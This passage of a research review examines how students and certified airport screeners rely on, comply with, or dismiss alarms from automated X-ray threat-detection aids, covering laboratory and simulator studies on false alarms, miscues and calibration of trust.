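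The students' reported trust rose with the aid's accuracy. In interviews, those with the 70% aid felt they had to check every "Safe" image and found the hidden-image format unacceptable, while those with the 90% aid were willing to let the software clear bags for them. The questionnaire is weaker evidence, because Zhou compared the formats on five dimensions of trust at three levels of accuracy and only one of the 15 comparisons was statistically significant, about as many as chance would produce.

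Showing where the suspected threat lies may be more useful than showing how certain the aid is. *Effects of Automation Failures During a Visual Inspection Task on Reliance* (Goh, 2005) compared a direct cue, a green circle around the suspected item, with an indirect cue, a green border around the whole image. Participants worked first with the aid and then without it, while a control group worked without it throughout. People used the direct cue more appropriately. They also benefited when the direct cue was more accurate, but greater accuracy in the indirect cue helped little. Participants could check a circle by looking inside it, but with a border they had to search the whole bag without knowing what had prompted the cue.

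Goh was also concerned that people who had relied on an aid would do worse once it was removed. They did better than the control group, and those who had used the more accurate circle did best. Eye tracking suggests that the circle led people to look at the target for longer, so they may have learned to recognise it. But a direct cue can draw attention away from the rest of the image. This matters most when the circle marks the wrong place and the threat is elsewhere, a problem that later simulator tests confirmed among working screeners.

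### False alarms and advance warning of them

Parasuraman and Riley say that false alarms are a common reason people stop using an aid. Bartlett tested whether false alarms do more harm than misses in a simulated baggage task with a 95%-accurate aid, separately varying how readily the aid and the participant reported a threat. False alarms did no more harm than misses. This is evidence against a general aversion to false alarms, but it has little bearing on the cry-wolf effect, which should depend on most alarms being false. Participants had far less reason to give up on Bartlett's aid than on one whose alarms are false 24 times out of 25.

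Sonar operators who search the seabed for mines have a similar problem, because navies set their detection software to raise many false alarms and miss few mines. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021) had 70 adults from a university community look for mines in sonar images with such an aid. Its false-alarm rate was 12% in one block and 24% in another. The researchers adjusted its miss rate so overall accuracy stayed at 83% and d′ at 2.00. Half the participants learned the false-alarm rate before each block, and the other half had to work it out for themselves.

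The informed group trusted the aid more. They were also about equally willing to report a mine in both blocks, while the uninformed group reported mines more readily when the aid alarmed more often. The script overstated the false alarm rate, giving it as 24% of all trials when it was 24% of the trials without a mine, or 12% of all trials. This exaggerated warning still went with higher trust, perhaps because each false alarm then matched what people expected.

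The information did not make participants better at finding mines. By their second unaided block, they were right on 84% of images, about as often as the aid. If their mistakes were independent of the aid's, and neither they nor the aid strongly favoured yes or no, they could have reached about 90% by making the best use of its yes-or-no answers. In the two aided blocks they were right on 81% and 82% of images, and their sensitivity at the higher false-alarm rate was significantly worse than in the second unaided block. Even if the informed group's extra trust was better calibrated, it did not improve their decisions.

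### Time pressure and shorter searches

Some earlier experiments found that people relied more on an aid under extreme time pressure. Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, tested this with 45 novices, who had either five or ten seconds for each X-ray image. Participants uncovered each image by moving a small window with the mouse, so the researchers could record how much of it they searched. In half the trials, a red or green signal showed whether the aid had detected a gun or knife anywhere in the bag. The aid was right 85% of the time, with eight false alarms and one missed threat in each block of 60 images.

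Time pressure reduced participants' accuracy from 90.4% with ten seconds per image to 83.7% with five, and most of the extra errors were misses. Accuracy was also slightly lower with the aid (86.3%) than without it (88.3%), a statistically significant difference. Participants showed no sign of relying on the aid more when they had less time.

Rieger and colleagues point out that people who are more accurate than their aid are right not to rely on it. This explanation fits the participants who had ten seconds, whose sensitivity averaged 2.81 against the aid's 2.59. It fits the five-second group less well, because their sensitivity averaged only 1.96, yet they seemed to rely on the aid no more than the ten-second group did. They may not have realised that the aid was better than they were, since their only feedback was a percentage after each block.

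When no threat was present, people with the aid stopped searching earlier and uncovered less of the image than people without it. Green signals accompanied most of these images, so this is fairly direct evidence that people search less when an aid indicates no threat, as the theory of complacency predicts. The experiment does not establish whether the shorter search leads to omission errors, because the aid missed only two threats in each participant's session, far too few to measure how often participants missed them too. Both misses came near the end of a block, which kept participants from learning early on that a green signal could be wrong.

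### Who uses the aid

In the experiments described so far, participants received advice whether they wanted it or not. Drzakowski (2005), in *The Effects of Person and Machine Characteristics on Operator Use and Monitoring*, separated the decision to consult an aid from the decision to check its answer. In this study, 253 undergraduates searched luggage images for guns and knives. At first, they could choose whether to run an "Automatic Weapon Detector" on each bag before deciding, but so few did so in the early sessions that Drzakowski changed the procedure. After the first 129 participants, the detector ran on every bag for the remaining 124.

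Among participants who could choose whether to use the detector, those who trusted it more before the task used it more (a standardised coefficient of 0.32, where 1 would be a perfect relationship). Their confidence in their own ability made no difference, either directly or by altering the effect of trust, although Lee and Moray had found that operators weigh trust against self-confidence. Drzakowski had tried to shift participants' self-confidence by falsely telling them that they had been right on 90% or 45% of the practice images, but this changed it only modestly. Some participants may also have avoided the detector to save time rather than because they distrusted it, since each scan took five seconds and finishing all 120 images in the 20 minutes allowed an average of ten seconds per image.

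For the group that had to use the detector, Drzakowski counted how many of its mistakes each person overruled. Those who reported more trust after the task had overruled fewer, but trust before the task did not significantly predict how many they would overrule. This may be because people who noticed more mistakes had good reason to trust the detector less, rather than because trust made people careless.

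How much people trust a machine before they have used it seems to depend partly on temperament. Drzakowski found that participants who were inclined to trust automation in general trusted the detector more at first, but this link had disappeared by the end of the task. Shirase's (2026) dissertation, *Emotional Tides in the Sea of Automation*, likewise found that a general propensity to trust strongly predicted initial trust in an X-ray screening aid. These findings fit the view that people rely on disposition until they have learned something about the system.

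Shirase mainly studied emotion, and tried to make people happy, interested, angry, sad or afraid before they used the aid. This worked for some of these emotions, but Shirase found no significant relationship between emotion and either trust or use. In Drzakowski's study, people who liked the detector used it much more (a correlation of 0.61). But Drzakowski measured liking after the task, and it overlapped so heavily with reported trust that the two were hard to tell apart. Drzakowski had also tried to make people like the detector by calling it "your automated assistant", but this failed. Shirase studied passing moods and Drzakowski studied opinions of a particular machine, and neither experiment shows that changing how people feel will change how they use an aid.

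Age had a clearer effect on results. In *Effects of Age on Utilization and Perceived Reliability*, McCarley, Wiegmann and colleagues (2003) gave a luggage task to 45 younger and 45 older adults, some of whom had an aid with a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 25%, which gives a d′ of 1.96. The aid improved only the younger group's sensitivity, but both groups judged it equally reliable, so their ratings alone would not have revealed the difference. McCarley and colleagues infer that the older participants made too little use of the aid's advice. Whether the advice came before or after the image made little difference to either group.

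*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a survey experiment with a much larger and more varied group of people, 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Respondents identified aircraft with advice from either a person or an AI system, whose competence the researchers described as higher or lower. People with the least knowledge and experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little were the most inclined to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those with the most. Task difficulty, general trust in AI and the description of the adviser also had effects.

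Horowitz and Kahn argue that the public can fairly stand in for the junior military personnel who would do such work, because they see no reason to think the two groups would identify aircraft differently. That is harder to accept for screening, which involves long training and daily practice with one machine. The pattern still suggests that brief staff introductions to AI might leave people with just enough knowledge to be overconfident. But the survey compared people who already differed in their knowledge of AI, and they may have differed in other ways that affect how they take advice.

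### What the laboratory isolates and what it leaves out

These designs are good at isolating the effect of advice on performance. The researchers know which images contain threats and can change one feature of the aid while holding its accuracy constant, as Knocton and colleagues did. Without this much control, no one could have shown that people with an aid do worse than the aid alone. Other researchers can also repeat the work, since *Assessment of vigilance performance and/or Reliance on Automated Decision Aids* is a public set of 150 luggage images whose difficulty its makers established with 990 online participants.

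How far that finding applies to screeners depends on their skill. Zhou's students practised on ten images, and Rieger's novices on fewer than 100. If a trained screener had the same d′ as the aid in the earlier example (2.95), each would be right in half of their disagreements, so following the aid in those cases would be no better than tossing a coin. Ideally combining their judgements would still raise d′ to 4.17. What counts as too little trust therefore depends on training, which is why Chavaillaz and colleagues gave the same aided task to 30 screeners and 31 students.

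Threats were also very common in these experiments. Rieger and Knocton put one in half of their images, and Zhou and Drzakowski put one in 30%. With Rieger's aid, 78% of alarms were true. If the same aid had the same hit and false-alarm rates at a checkpoint where 1% of bags held a test item, only about 3.5% of its alarms would be true. A participant who follows most alarms in the laboratory has correctly learned that they are usually true there, but might learn to ignore the same aid at an airport. Boskemper and colleagues found similar performance when they varied prevalence, but a session of about an hour cannot reproduce months of alarms, nearly all of them false.

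Mistakes had little consequence for participants, and the payments could encourage odd strategies. Under Drzakowski's points system, the penalty for a miss was four times the penalty for a needless search. With weapons in 30% of bags, a student who searched every bag without looking would have gained an average of 12.5 points a bag, before the small deduction for time. These searches didn't require anyone to open a bag or keep passengers waiting.

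Participants could also usually overrule the aid, which resembles on-screen alarm resolution but not a checkpoint where every alarmed bag goes to secondary search. Only Zhou's hidden-image format seriously restricted their choices. Because this format changed which decisions were left to participants, Zhou excluded it from the performance analysis and compared it with the other formats only on trust.

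## Simulator tests with working screeners: false alarms

Most laboratory participants have little skill with which to judge an aid's advice and no experience using one. Certified screeners may have both, so researchers also test them on simulators that copy the checkpoint display. Because the researchers know which alarms are true, they can count how many true alarms the screeners dismiss, which nobody can do at a checkpoint.

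### Advice compared with an automated decision

Hättenschwiler, Sterchi and colleagues (2018), in *Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage*, ran two experiments with screeners at two international airports. They compared screening with no aid, with an explosives aid (EDSCB) used as advice, and with an EDSCB whose automated decision sends every bag that triggers an alarm to secondary search. Detection was best with the automated decision. The combined false-alarm rate of screener and machine was slightly higher, but the researchers considered it still acceptable for an airport.

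This result follows partly from the rules for handling alarms. Under an automated decision, nobody can dismiss a true alarm, so the screener and the aid together find at least everything that the aid marks. Under on-screen alarm resolution, they could find just as much with fewer searches if screeners dismissed only false alarms, but in the experiments screeners also dismissed some true ones. The number of extra searches under an automated decision depends heavily on the aid, because every false alarm leads to a search. A small rise in searches with one machine is therefore little guide to the rise with a machine that alarms on a fifth of harmless bags.

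The aid helped newer screeners more than experienced ones. Experienced screeners improved with the EDSCB only on the harder explosive targets. One likely reason is that they already detected the easier ones well, which left the aid little to add. Screeners with less than a year in the job improved substantially on both. However, the screeners at the two airports differed in familiarity with automated aids as well as in experience, so inexperience alone may not explain the newer screeners' larger gain.

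### Three simulated aids

Hättenschwiler and colleagues had simulated an aid that works from a single view of the bag. Aviation authorities wanted to know whether screeners would also ignore alarms from the multi-view aids that airports more commonly use. Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger also wanted to know whether a lower false-alarm rate would help. They studied both questions with 122 screeners in *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*. Huegli summarised the results in CASRA's newsletter, *Science & Security* (2021).

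The screeners searched images of cabin bags, each shown from two sides, for guns, knives and two kinds of explosive target, one much harder to recognise than the other. Red frames marked areas that might contain explosive, and the screeners decided how to respond. *Human-automation interaction in a simulated cabin baggage screening task* (Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger, 2019), a conference talk on what appears to be the same experiment, describes four groups, one without an aid and three with different aids. There were 118 screeners according to the talk, so each group probably had about 30.

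| Simulated aid | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | PPV | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 86% aid | 86% | 20% | 1.92 | about 30% | 28% |
| The 60% aid | 60% | 5% | 1.90 | about 50% | 48% |
| The 21% aid | 21% | 5% | 0.84 | about 30% | 32% |

The 86% aid resembled the multi-view machines then in use and had the same rates as Aid A in the example of 10,000 bags. The 60% aid separates explosives from harmless bags equally well but alarms only on stronger evidence. The 21% aid represents a policy of using the 86% aid on only a quarter of bags, chosen by the risk of the passenger and the flight. This divides both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate by about four and leaves the PPV unchanged.

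With these three aids, the researchers could separate the number of false alarms from the share of alarms that are false. The 21% aid gave a quarter as many false alarms as the 86% aid, but screeners complied with it only slightly more. The 60% aid gave as many false alarms as the 21% aid, but compliance was 16 percentage points higher. Compliance therefore varied with PPV rather than with the number of false alarms.

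The aids improved detection mainly for the harder explosives. Screeners were confident about the easier ones and found 79–88% of them, far more than the 60% aid or the 21% aid marked, so advice made little difference. On the harder explosives, screeners were less confident and performed worse unaided, and the two aids with a d′ of about 1.9 helped a great deal. Hättenschwiler and colleagues also found that aids help most where unaided skill is low.

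Even so, screeners with the 86% aid dismissed about half of its true alarms on the harder explosives, so they accepted correct alarms on only about 43% of those explosives. If they had also found all of the 14% that the aid left unmarked, they would have reached only about 57%, well below the 86% that the aid marked. Screeners with the 60% aid also found fewer of the harder explosives than it marked. Like many students in laboratory experiments, they did better with the aid than without it, but worse than if they had copied it.

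Screeners let through half the marked explosives among the harder targets, but they were much better at clearing false alarms. All three aided groups stopped only slightly more harmless bags than the group without an aid. Their rates were similar, even though the 86% aid alarmed on four times as many harmless bags as the others. Clearing false alarms is most of the purpose of on-screen alarm resolution, and would keep queues short at an airport, where CASRA considers it impractical to send 20% of bags to secondary search.

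### Compliance from a screener who ignores the aid

The compliance rates seem to reflect calibrated trust. When about 30% of alarms were true, screeners agreed with 28% or 32% of them, and when about half were true, they agreed with 48%. Hügli and colleagues suggest that screeners were probability matching, especially on difficult targets, as some students in the chemical-plant experiments seemed to do. Under both explanations, screeners would have had to notice how often the aid was right and adjust to it.

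A screener who paid no attention to the aid could produce much the same figures, because compliance counts every threat reported on an alarmed image, whatever the reason for the report. If the screener's mistakes are independent of the aid's, the expected rate is:

Compliance = PPV × screener's hit rate + (1 − PPV) × screener's false-alarm rate

Suppose a screener never looks at the frames, finds 80% of threats and wrongly flags 5% of harmless bags. With an aid whose PPV is 30%, this screener's compliance would be 0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 5%, or 27.5%. With a PPV of 50%, it would be 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 5%, or 42.5%. Observed compliance was 28% and 32% at the lower PPV and 48% at the higher one.

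The screener was the same in both cases. Compliance rose because more of the alarmed bags contained explosives, and the screener reports those bags more often than harmless ones. The same would happen with anyone who can tell threats from harmless bags. Each additional percentage point of PPV raises compliance by the difference between the screener's own hit and false-alarm rates, which here is 0.75 of a point. How steeply compliance rises therefore depends on how well the screener reads images, and it would rise even if the screener had no opinion of the aid.

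The calculation gives a 15-point gap in compliance between the 86% aid and the 60% aid, but the observed gap was 20 points. Rounding may explain some of the difference. All three PPVs are consistent with about one image in 12 containing an explosive. At that prevalence, the PPV would be 28% for the 86% aid and 52% for the 60% aid. The imaginary screener's compliance would then be 26% and 44%, a gap of 18 points.

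Independence is a strong assumption too, since a harmless object that sets off the aid may also look odd to a person. If the screener wrongly flagged 10% of the falsely alarmed bags instead of 5%, compliance would be 31% at a PPV of 30%, and 45% at a PPV of 50%. The higher figure is then closer to what the researchers observed, again assuming that the screener ignores the aid.

The 80% and 5% are invented, and a single hit rate leaves out the large difference between easier and harder explosives, so the calculation can't establish that screeners ignored the frames. But it shows that compliance would match PPV whether or not screeners were calibrated, which removes the main reason for reading that match as calibration.

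### Why following more true alarms doesn't settle it

Screeners in the 2020 experiment complied more with true alarms than with false ones. CASRA correctly concludes that they were not ignoring alarms at random. This difference also rules out the simplest kind of probability matching, in which a person follows a fixed share of alarms regardless of the image. It doesn't show that anyone used the aid, however, because the bags with true alarms contain explosives, which screeners might spot without it. The imaginary screener who ignores every frame would still appear to follow 80% of true alarms and 5% of false ones.

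The table below compares that screener with two others, also invented. One has the same skill but accepts weaker evidence after an alarm, which raises the hit rate in those cases to 90% and the false-alarm rate to 11%. The other doesn't examine the image and follows a random share of alarms equal to the PPV.

| Imaginary screener | Compliance at a PPV of 30% | Compliance at a PPV of 50% | True alarms followed | False alarms followed |
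|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the aid | 27.5% | 42.5% | 80% | 5% |
| Accepts weaker evidence after an alarm | 35% | 51% | 90% | 11% |
| Follows a random share of alarms | 30% | 50% | 30% or 50% | 30% or 50% |

Overall compliance barely distinguishes the three screeners. Counting true and false alarms separately identifies the one who follows alarms at random, but the other two still look alike. The figures of 90% and 11% could come from a slightly more suspicious screener who never looked at a frame. To tell these two apart, one has to know how the same screener, or a comparable one, judges the same images without the aid.

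In 2022, Huegli and colleagues published the separate counts for the 64 screeners in their experiment who had an aid. These screeners were in two groups, one of which had harder-to-read images. In each group, the aid marked 12 of 16 explosives and gave 34 false alarms, so 26% of its alarms were correct (the PPV).

| | Easier images | Harder images |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms followed | 58% | 46% |
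| False alarms followed | 13% | 8% |
| Overall compliance, calculated from these rates | 25% | 18% |

On the easier images, overall compliance almost exactly equalled the PPV, as it would for a perfect probability matcher. But screeners did not choose which alarms to follow at random, which would have meant following about 26% of both true and false alarms. On the harder images compliance was lower although the PPV was the same, so compliance evidently depended on how well screeners could read the image as well as on how often the aid was right. Huegli and colleagues suggest that compliance may reflect a rule of thumb, such as probability matching, rather than screeners' actual trust in the aid.

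The same counts can be used to test calibration more directly. On the easier images, each screener dismissed an average of about five true alarms and 30 false ones, so about one in seven dismissed alarms was for a real explosive. On the harder images it was about one in six. Under the cost rule, dismissing these alarms makes sense only if a missed bomb is no worse than five or six needless searches. By that standard, the screeners trusted the alarms far too little for the experiment. Their responses may still have been sensible for work, where a much smaller share of alarms is true and searches take time. They did not have to open bags in the simulator, but they could have kept habits learned at the checkpoint.

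### What the unaided groups add

In the 2020 experiment, the comparison with unaided screeners is better evidence that screeners used the frames than any compliance rate. Screeners with either of the two better aids found many more of the harder explosives than unaided screeners did, so they can't have ignored the frames altogether. The aided and unaided groups performed similarly on the easier explosives, so screeners who ignored the aid would have produced nearly the same result.

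Compliance was higher for the easier explosives than for the harder ones, even though the aid made little difference for the easier ones and a large difference for the harder ones. Screeners agreed with alarms on easier targets largely because they would have found those targets anyway, as CASRA also infers. A manager who compared the two kinds of target by compliance would therefore wrongly conclude that screeners made more use of the aid for the easier ones.

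The comparison with unaided screeners also affects how to interpret the dismissed alarms. If screeners would have missed, say, 70% of the harder explosives without the aid, then following half of the true alarms on them is a considerable improvement. If they would have missed 50%, the frames achieved nothing. The figure of one half measures how far screeners fell short of the aid, which matters greatly for security, but not how much the aid influenced them.

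In the 2022 experiment, the unaided group saw only the easier images. Screeners with the aid found more explosives than this group, but they also stopped nearly twice as many harmless bags. One would expect both to rise if a frame leads people to accept weaker evidence. No unaided group saw the harder images, so following 46% of true alarms might mean that screeners made some use of the aid or almost none.

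Even with a stricter definition of compliance, a study still needs a group that works without an aid. In 2025, Huegli and colleagues counted a response as compliant only if the screener also clicked on the area that the aid had marked. This avoids crediting the aid when a screener stops the bag because of something elsewhere in it. Screeners complied far more with correct alarms than with incorrect ones, and the researchers take this as evidence that screeners actively processed the alarms. But someone who recognised the explosive without help would click in the same place. The screeners found 90–93% of explosives with an aid that marked only 75%, so they recognised many on their own. All three groups in the experiment had an aid, so there was no unaided group to compare them with.

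Researchers usually call these dismissals a cry-wolf effect, which implies that earlier false alarms caused them. The 2020 experiment gives this explanation some support. The 86% and 60% aids had nearly the same d′, but screeners ignored true alarms especially often with the 86% aid, most of whose alarms were false. A clean test would require both aids to mark explosives that are equally hard to recognize, because people more readily dismiss a frame around something that looks harmless.

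Image difficulty separately affects how often screeners dismiss true alarms. In the 2022 experiment, both aided groups had 34 false alarms, yet screeners dismissed 42% of true alarms on the easier images and 54% on the harder ones, so the number of false alarms can't explain the difference. Huegli and colleagues argue that false alarms and difficulty work together, because people who can't recognise a true alarm have only their experience of false ones to go on. This would also explain why the screeners' dismissals were selective but still prevented so many detections. They looked inside the frame, but what they saw was often too ambiguous to overcome their expectation that the alarm was false.

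### From the simulator to the checkpoint

The aids in these experiments were simulated, and the researchers chose their hit and false-alarm rates. In the 2022 and 2025 experiments, X-ray experts placed the frames by hand to make them realistic. A real machine has its own pattern of mistakes, and a screener who works with it every day may learn which harmless goods tend to set it off. That knowledge would make it easier to dismiss false alarms without also dismissing true ones. But it could also lead screeners to dismiss a frame at a glance whenever the marked object resembled something that often causes false alarms.

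Screeners also took part in only one session per experiment. In 2022 and 2025 the researchers told them the aid's hit and false-alarm rates and gave them practice images with feedback, so they started with much better information about the aid than screeners usually get at a checkpoint. A session of 60 to 90 minutes can show how people respond to an aid after such an introduction, but not how their trust changes over months of alarms.

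Threats were also far more common in the 2020 experiment than at checkpoints. Judging by the PPVs, about one image in 12 held an explosive, whereas CASRA estimates that real or simulated explosives appear in 1–2% of checkpoint images, even with threat image projection and covert tests. At that rate, the PPV of the 86% aid would be about 4–8% instead of 30%. If compliance tracks PPV because screeners match it at random, they would miss nearly every marked explosive at a PPV of 4%. If they instead ignore the aid and search as well as before, their overall compliance would also be low, about 8% for the imaginary screener, but they would still find 80% of the marked explosives.

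Real screeners probably lie somewhere between these extremes, and they may be worse at finding threats simply because threats are rare. A low compliance rate at an airport would be consistent with either extreme, so it can't be used as a sign that screeners have stopped examining alarms.

Better machines should reduce the problem. In 2021, CASRA reported that some newer multi-view aids had hit rates above 80% with false-alarm rates below 10%, and expected computed tomography systems to bring false alarms below 5%. CASRA also recommended instructing screeners to send every alarmed bag to secondary search whenever the PPV is below 50%. If 1% of bags hold an explosive, an aid with a hit rate of 80% would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.8% to reach a PPV of 50%, so for now the recommendation applies to practically every EDSCB in ordinary use.

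## Simulator tests with working screeners: missed threats and misplaced alarms

Sending every alarmed bag to secondary search would keep screeners from dismissing true alarms, but it would not help with threats the aid has not marked. Screeners have to find those themselves, and after a miscue they also have to look outside the frame for the real threat. Two simulator experiments tested how well certified screeners do this.

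### Explosives without a frame

In their 2022 experiment, Huegli and colleagues analysed the answers of 98 screeners, 34 without an aid and 64 with one. The aid put a frame around 12 of the 16 explosives, a hit rate of 75%, and had a false-alarm rate of 9%. Screeners with the aid missed 60% of the four unframed explosives on the easier images and 82% on the harder ones. They also dismissed about half of the true alarms, so they found only about 54% of all the explosives on the easier images and 39% on the harder ones, well below the aid's 75%.

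Huegli and colleagues conclude that screeners missed most of the unmarked explosives because they relied too much on the aid. They also call this reliance rational, because nearly all the unmarked images were free of explosives. Overall, one image in 24 held an explosive, but only one in 85 unmarked images did. This lower rate is a good reason to want stronger evidence before stopping an unmarked bag, but not to search less, because the aid did not look for guns or knives, and about one unmarked image in nine held a prohibited item of some kind.

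### How much of this was over-reliance

All these misses are omission errors, but the aid may not have caused them. A screener who cannot recognise an explosive will miss it with or without an aid, so over-reliance explains only the misses beyond the number an unaided group makes.

No unaided group saw the harder images, so it is unclear how much of the 82% miss rate was due to the aid. A rough comparison is possible for the easier images. Screeners with the aid found about 54% of all the explosives, significantly more than the unaided group, so the unaided group must have missed more than 46%. If the four unmarked explosives were about as hard to recognise as the rest, unaided screeners would have missed more than 46% of those too. Over-reliance would then explain at most 14 percentage points of the 60% miss rate, and possibly none.

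This estimate depends on only four images, and the experts who placed the frames by hand may have left unmarked some explosives that were unusually hard or easy to see. But the unaided group judged the same easier images, so Huegli and colleagues could largely settle the question for that condition by reporting how many of the four that group missed.

Other results give little sign that screeners searched unmarked images less carefully. The aid never marked guns or knives, but screeners found them in the easier images about as well with the aid as without it. They also spent about as long on harmless images in both conditions. If they had only glanced at unmarked images, they would probably have missed more weapons, unless the weapons were so easy to see that a glance was enough.

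The increase in misses on the harder images looks less like over-reliance once it is set beside the other responses:

| | Easier images | Harder images |
|---|---|---|
| Explosives found, with a frame | 58% | 46% |
| Explosives found, without a frame | 40% | 18% |
| Harmless images rejected, with a frame | 13% | 8% |
| Harmless images rejected, without a frame | 9% | 3% |

On the harder images, screeners rejected fewer bags in all four categories. These rates give a d′ for unmarked images of about 1.1 in the easier condition and 1.0 in the harder one, and for marked images of about 1.3 in both. By this measure, screeners separated explosives from harmless bags almost equally well in the two conditions, but required stronger evidence to reject a bag when the images were harder.

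Huegli and colleagues interpret the extra dismissed alarms as a stronger cry-wolf effect and the extra omission errors as greater over-reliance. A greater reluctance to reject doubtful bags would explain both, though screeners were evidently no more reluctant to reject bags with knives, which they found slightly more often on the harder images. Reluctance also fits the pattern better than a change in trust, because screeners followed fewer of the aid's alarms, and greater trust should have led them to follow more.

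The calculation assumes that explosives vary no more than harmless bags in how suspicious they look. If explosives varied 1.5 times as much, the same rates would mean that the harder images nearly halved screeners' ability to pick out unmarked explosives. Some of the extra misses would then come from difficulty seeing the explosive, which is also not over-reliance.

The table suggests that the frames affected detection. Screeners found marked explosives more often than unmarked ones, by 18 percentage points on the easier images and 28 on the harder ones. If the marked and unmarked explosives were equally recognisable, this gap combines what screeners gained when a frame was present with what they lost when it was absent. Without an unaided group, the gain and the loss can't be separated on the harder images.

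The 2025 experiment by Huegli and colleagues gives another reason to think that difficulty explains many of the misses. Its aid was about as accurate as the 2022 aid and also marked only 75% of the explosives, yet screeners found 90–93%. Even if they accepted every true alarm, they missed at most 40% of the 16 unmarked explosives, compared with 60% and 82% in 2022. Explosives were also more common in the later experiment, at 12% of images instead of 4%, which may have made screeners more willing to report them.

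An airport would lose these finds under an alarm-only workflow. CATSA, Canada's screening authority, is testing such a workflow with APIDS, according to its *Beyond the Checkpoint* (2026).

### Frames in the wrong place

The main purpose of the 2025 experiment was to study miscues. Huegli and colleagues tested 112 screeners and analysed 99, after removing six who had not finished and seven with unusually low detection rates. All of them searched for explosives, guns and knives with an explosives aid that gave 48 true alarms and 32 wrong ones. The three groups differed only in where the wrong alarms appeared:

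| Group | On harmless images | On images with a gun | On images with a knife |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms only | 32 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed errors | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| Miscues only | 0 | 16 | 16 |

The screeners knew that a wrong alarm could appear on a bag with a gun or knife elsewhere in it, but not how often this would happen.

The false-alarms-only group found the most knives. Detection rates in the other two groups were about 8 percentage points lower and did not differ significantly from each other. For guns, which are easier to recognise, the miscues-only group did about as well as the false-alarms-only group, and the mixed-errors group did worse. Detection of explosives did not differ significantly between the groups, as expected, since no image with an explosive had a miscue.

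Averaging over all the knives probably understates the effect of a single miscue. The set included 32 knives, so only half of them came with a miscue in the miscues-only group. If miscues did not affect detection of the other half, they must have cut detection by about 16 points on the images where they appeared. In the mixed-errors group, only a quarter of the knives came with a miscue, so the same assumption implies a drop of about 32 points.

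Huegli and colleagues suggest why miscues might do more harm when mixed with ordinary false alarms. In the miscues-only group, a wrong frame always meant that the bag held a gun or knife, so screeners could learn to keep looking, whereas in the mixed-errors group the bag might be harmless. But the mixed-errors group may also have had weaker screeners by chance. It had the lowest detection rate for explosives too, at 90% against 92% and 93%, although that difference could easily be due to chance. Comparing detection rates for knives with and without a miscue within each group would help to separate the two explanations.

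Screeners got credit for finding a threat only if they clicked on it. If someone clicked on the frame instead and answered "NOT OK", the researchers counted the knife as missed. At a checkpoint, that bag would go to secondary search, where a colleague might find the knife. The 8-point loss therefore includes an unknown number of knives in bags that screeners would have stopped.

### Why screeners might miss the knife

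Huegli and colleagues think that a miscue may lead screeners to stop searching too early. They draw on research in radiology and visual search, in which people who have found one target often miss another in the same image, especially if the two look different. Conspicuous distractors can also make people stop searching sooner. A screener who has examined a frame and found no explosive may feel finished with the bag before looking properly for a knife.

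Response times neither confirm nor rule out that screeners stopped searching early. Those who did should have answered faster, but the three groups took about equally long over images with guns and knives. Stopping early may have saved only about as much time as screeners spent on the frame. The averages also include many images without a miscue, which would dilute any difference. Screeners may instead have kept searching and looked straight at the knife, but failed to recognise it because the frame had led them to expect an explosive.

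The effect was smaller than in an earlier experiment with students, who missed most targets when a miscue was present. Huegli and colleagues suggest that colour images may have helped the screeners, because the students had worked with black-and-white ones. The screeners' training is another difference.

### Recognising a miscue

Screeners complied far more with true alarms than with wrong ones, and they complied with wrong alarms least in the miscues-only group. Huegli and colleagues infer that screeners recognised many miscues and adapted to them.

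Some of this difference may arise because screeners counted as complying only if they clicked on the marked area. A screener who spots a gun elsewhere in the bag will click on the gun instead, which lowers compliance with the miscue even if the screener gave the frame no thought. This cannot happen on a harmless image, which contains no gun.

The miscues-only group could also have made much better use of its alarms. Every alarmed image in that group held a prohibited item, an explosive in 48 cases and a gun or knife in the other 32. Screeners who had worked this out would have rejected every bag with a frame and, if the frame held no explosive, searched the rest of the image until they found the weapon. But this group found fewer knives than the group whose wrong alarms were all on harmless bags, so any adaptation was incomplete. Screeners had feedback only on the 66 practice images, which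 gave them little chance to notice the pattern.

### The case against complacency

Huegli and colleagues reject complacency as an explanation, because screeners could not have responded so differently to true and wrong alarms without examining them. The results for harmless bags support this. The group given only false alarms saw frames on 32 harmless images and the group given only miscues saw none, yet the two groups rejected harmless bags at similar rates. Reported trust did not differ between the groups either.

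The researchers add that screeners cannot become complacent when only 48 of 80 alarms are correct. That is a good argument about alarms, and it would be stronger at an airport, because if 1% of bags held an explosive, about 10% of the same aid's alarms would be correct, instead of 60%. But complacency is a greater danger when no frame appears, because then the aid is nearly always right, and a screener who is wary of every alarm could still become careless about unmarked bags. At 1% prevalence, only about one unmarked bag in 370 would hold an explosive, compared with one in 28 in the experiment.

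In the 2022 experiment, Huegli and colleagues found evidence against complacency about unmarked images. On the easier set, screeners cleared 91% of the unmarked harmless images but only 60% of the unmarked explosives. If they had cleared every unmarked image without looking, both figures would have been 100%. The screeners therefore did not neglect unmarked images completely, but they may have searched them for somewhat less time.

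### Miscues at a real checkpoint

Huegli and colleagues expect miscues to do more harm at work than in the simulator, because people miss rare targets more often. That may well be true of each miscue, but miscues should also be much less common at work. If 100 of 10,000 bags held a test explosive and another 100 held a test gun or knife, an aid with a false-alarm rate of 7% would give 693 wrong alarms. If it alarmed on bags with a gun or knife as often as on harmless bags, only about seven of those wrong alarms would be miscues.

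Those seven bags are 7% of the bags with a gun or knife, whereas in the miscues-only group half of such images had a miscue. If each miscue reduced the chance of finding the weapon by 16 percentage points, overall detection of guns and knives would fall by about one point, and at 32 points per miscue it would fall by about two. The 8-point loss in the simulator is therefore a poor forecast of the loss at a checkpoint, even if it correctly measures the effect on screeners.

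Screeners would also find it harder to learn from miscues because they are rare. In this example, 99 out of 100 wrong frames are on bags without a gun or knife. A screener who checked the frame, found nothing and moved on would nearly always be right, and would seldom hear about the exceptions.

### False alarms that look like weapons

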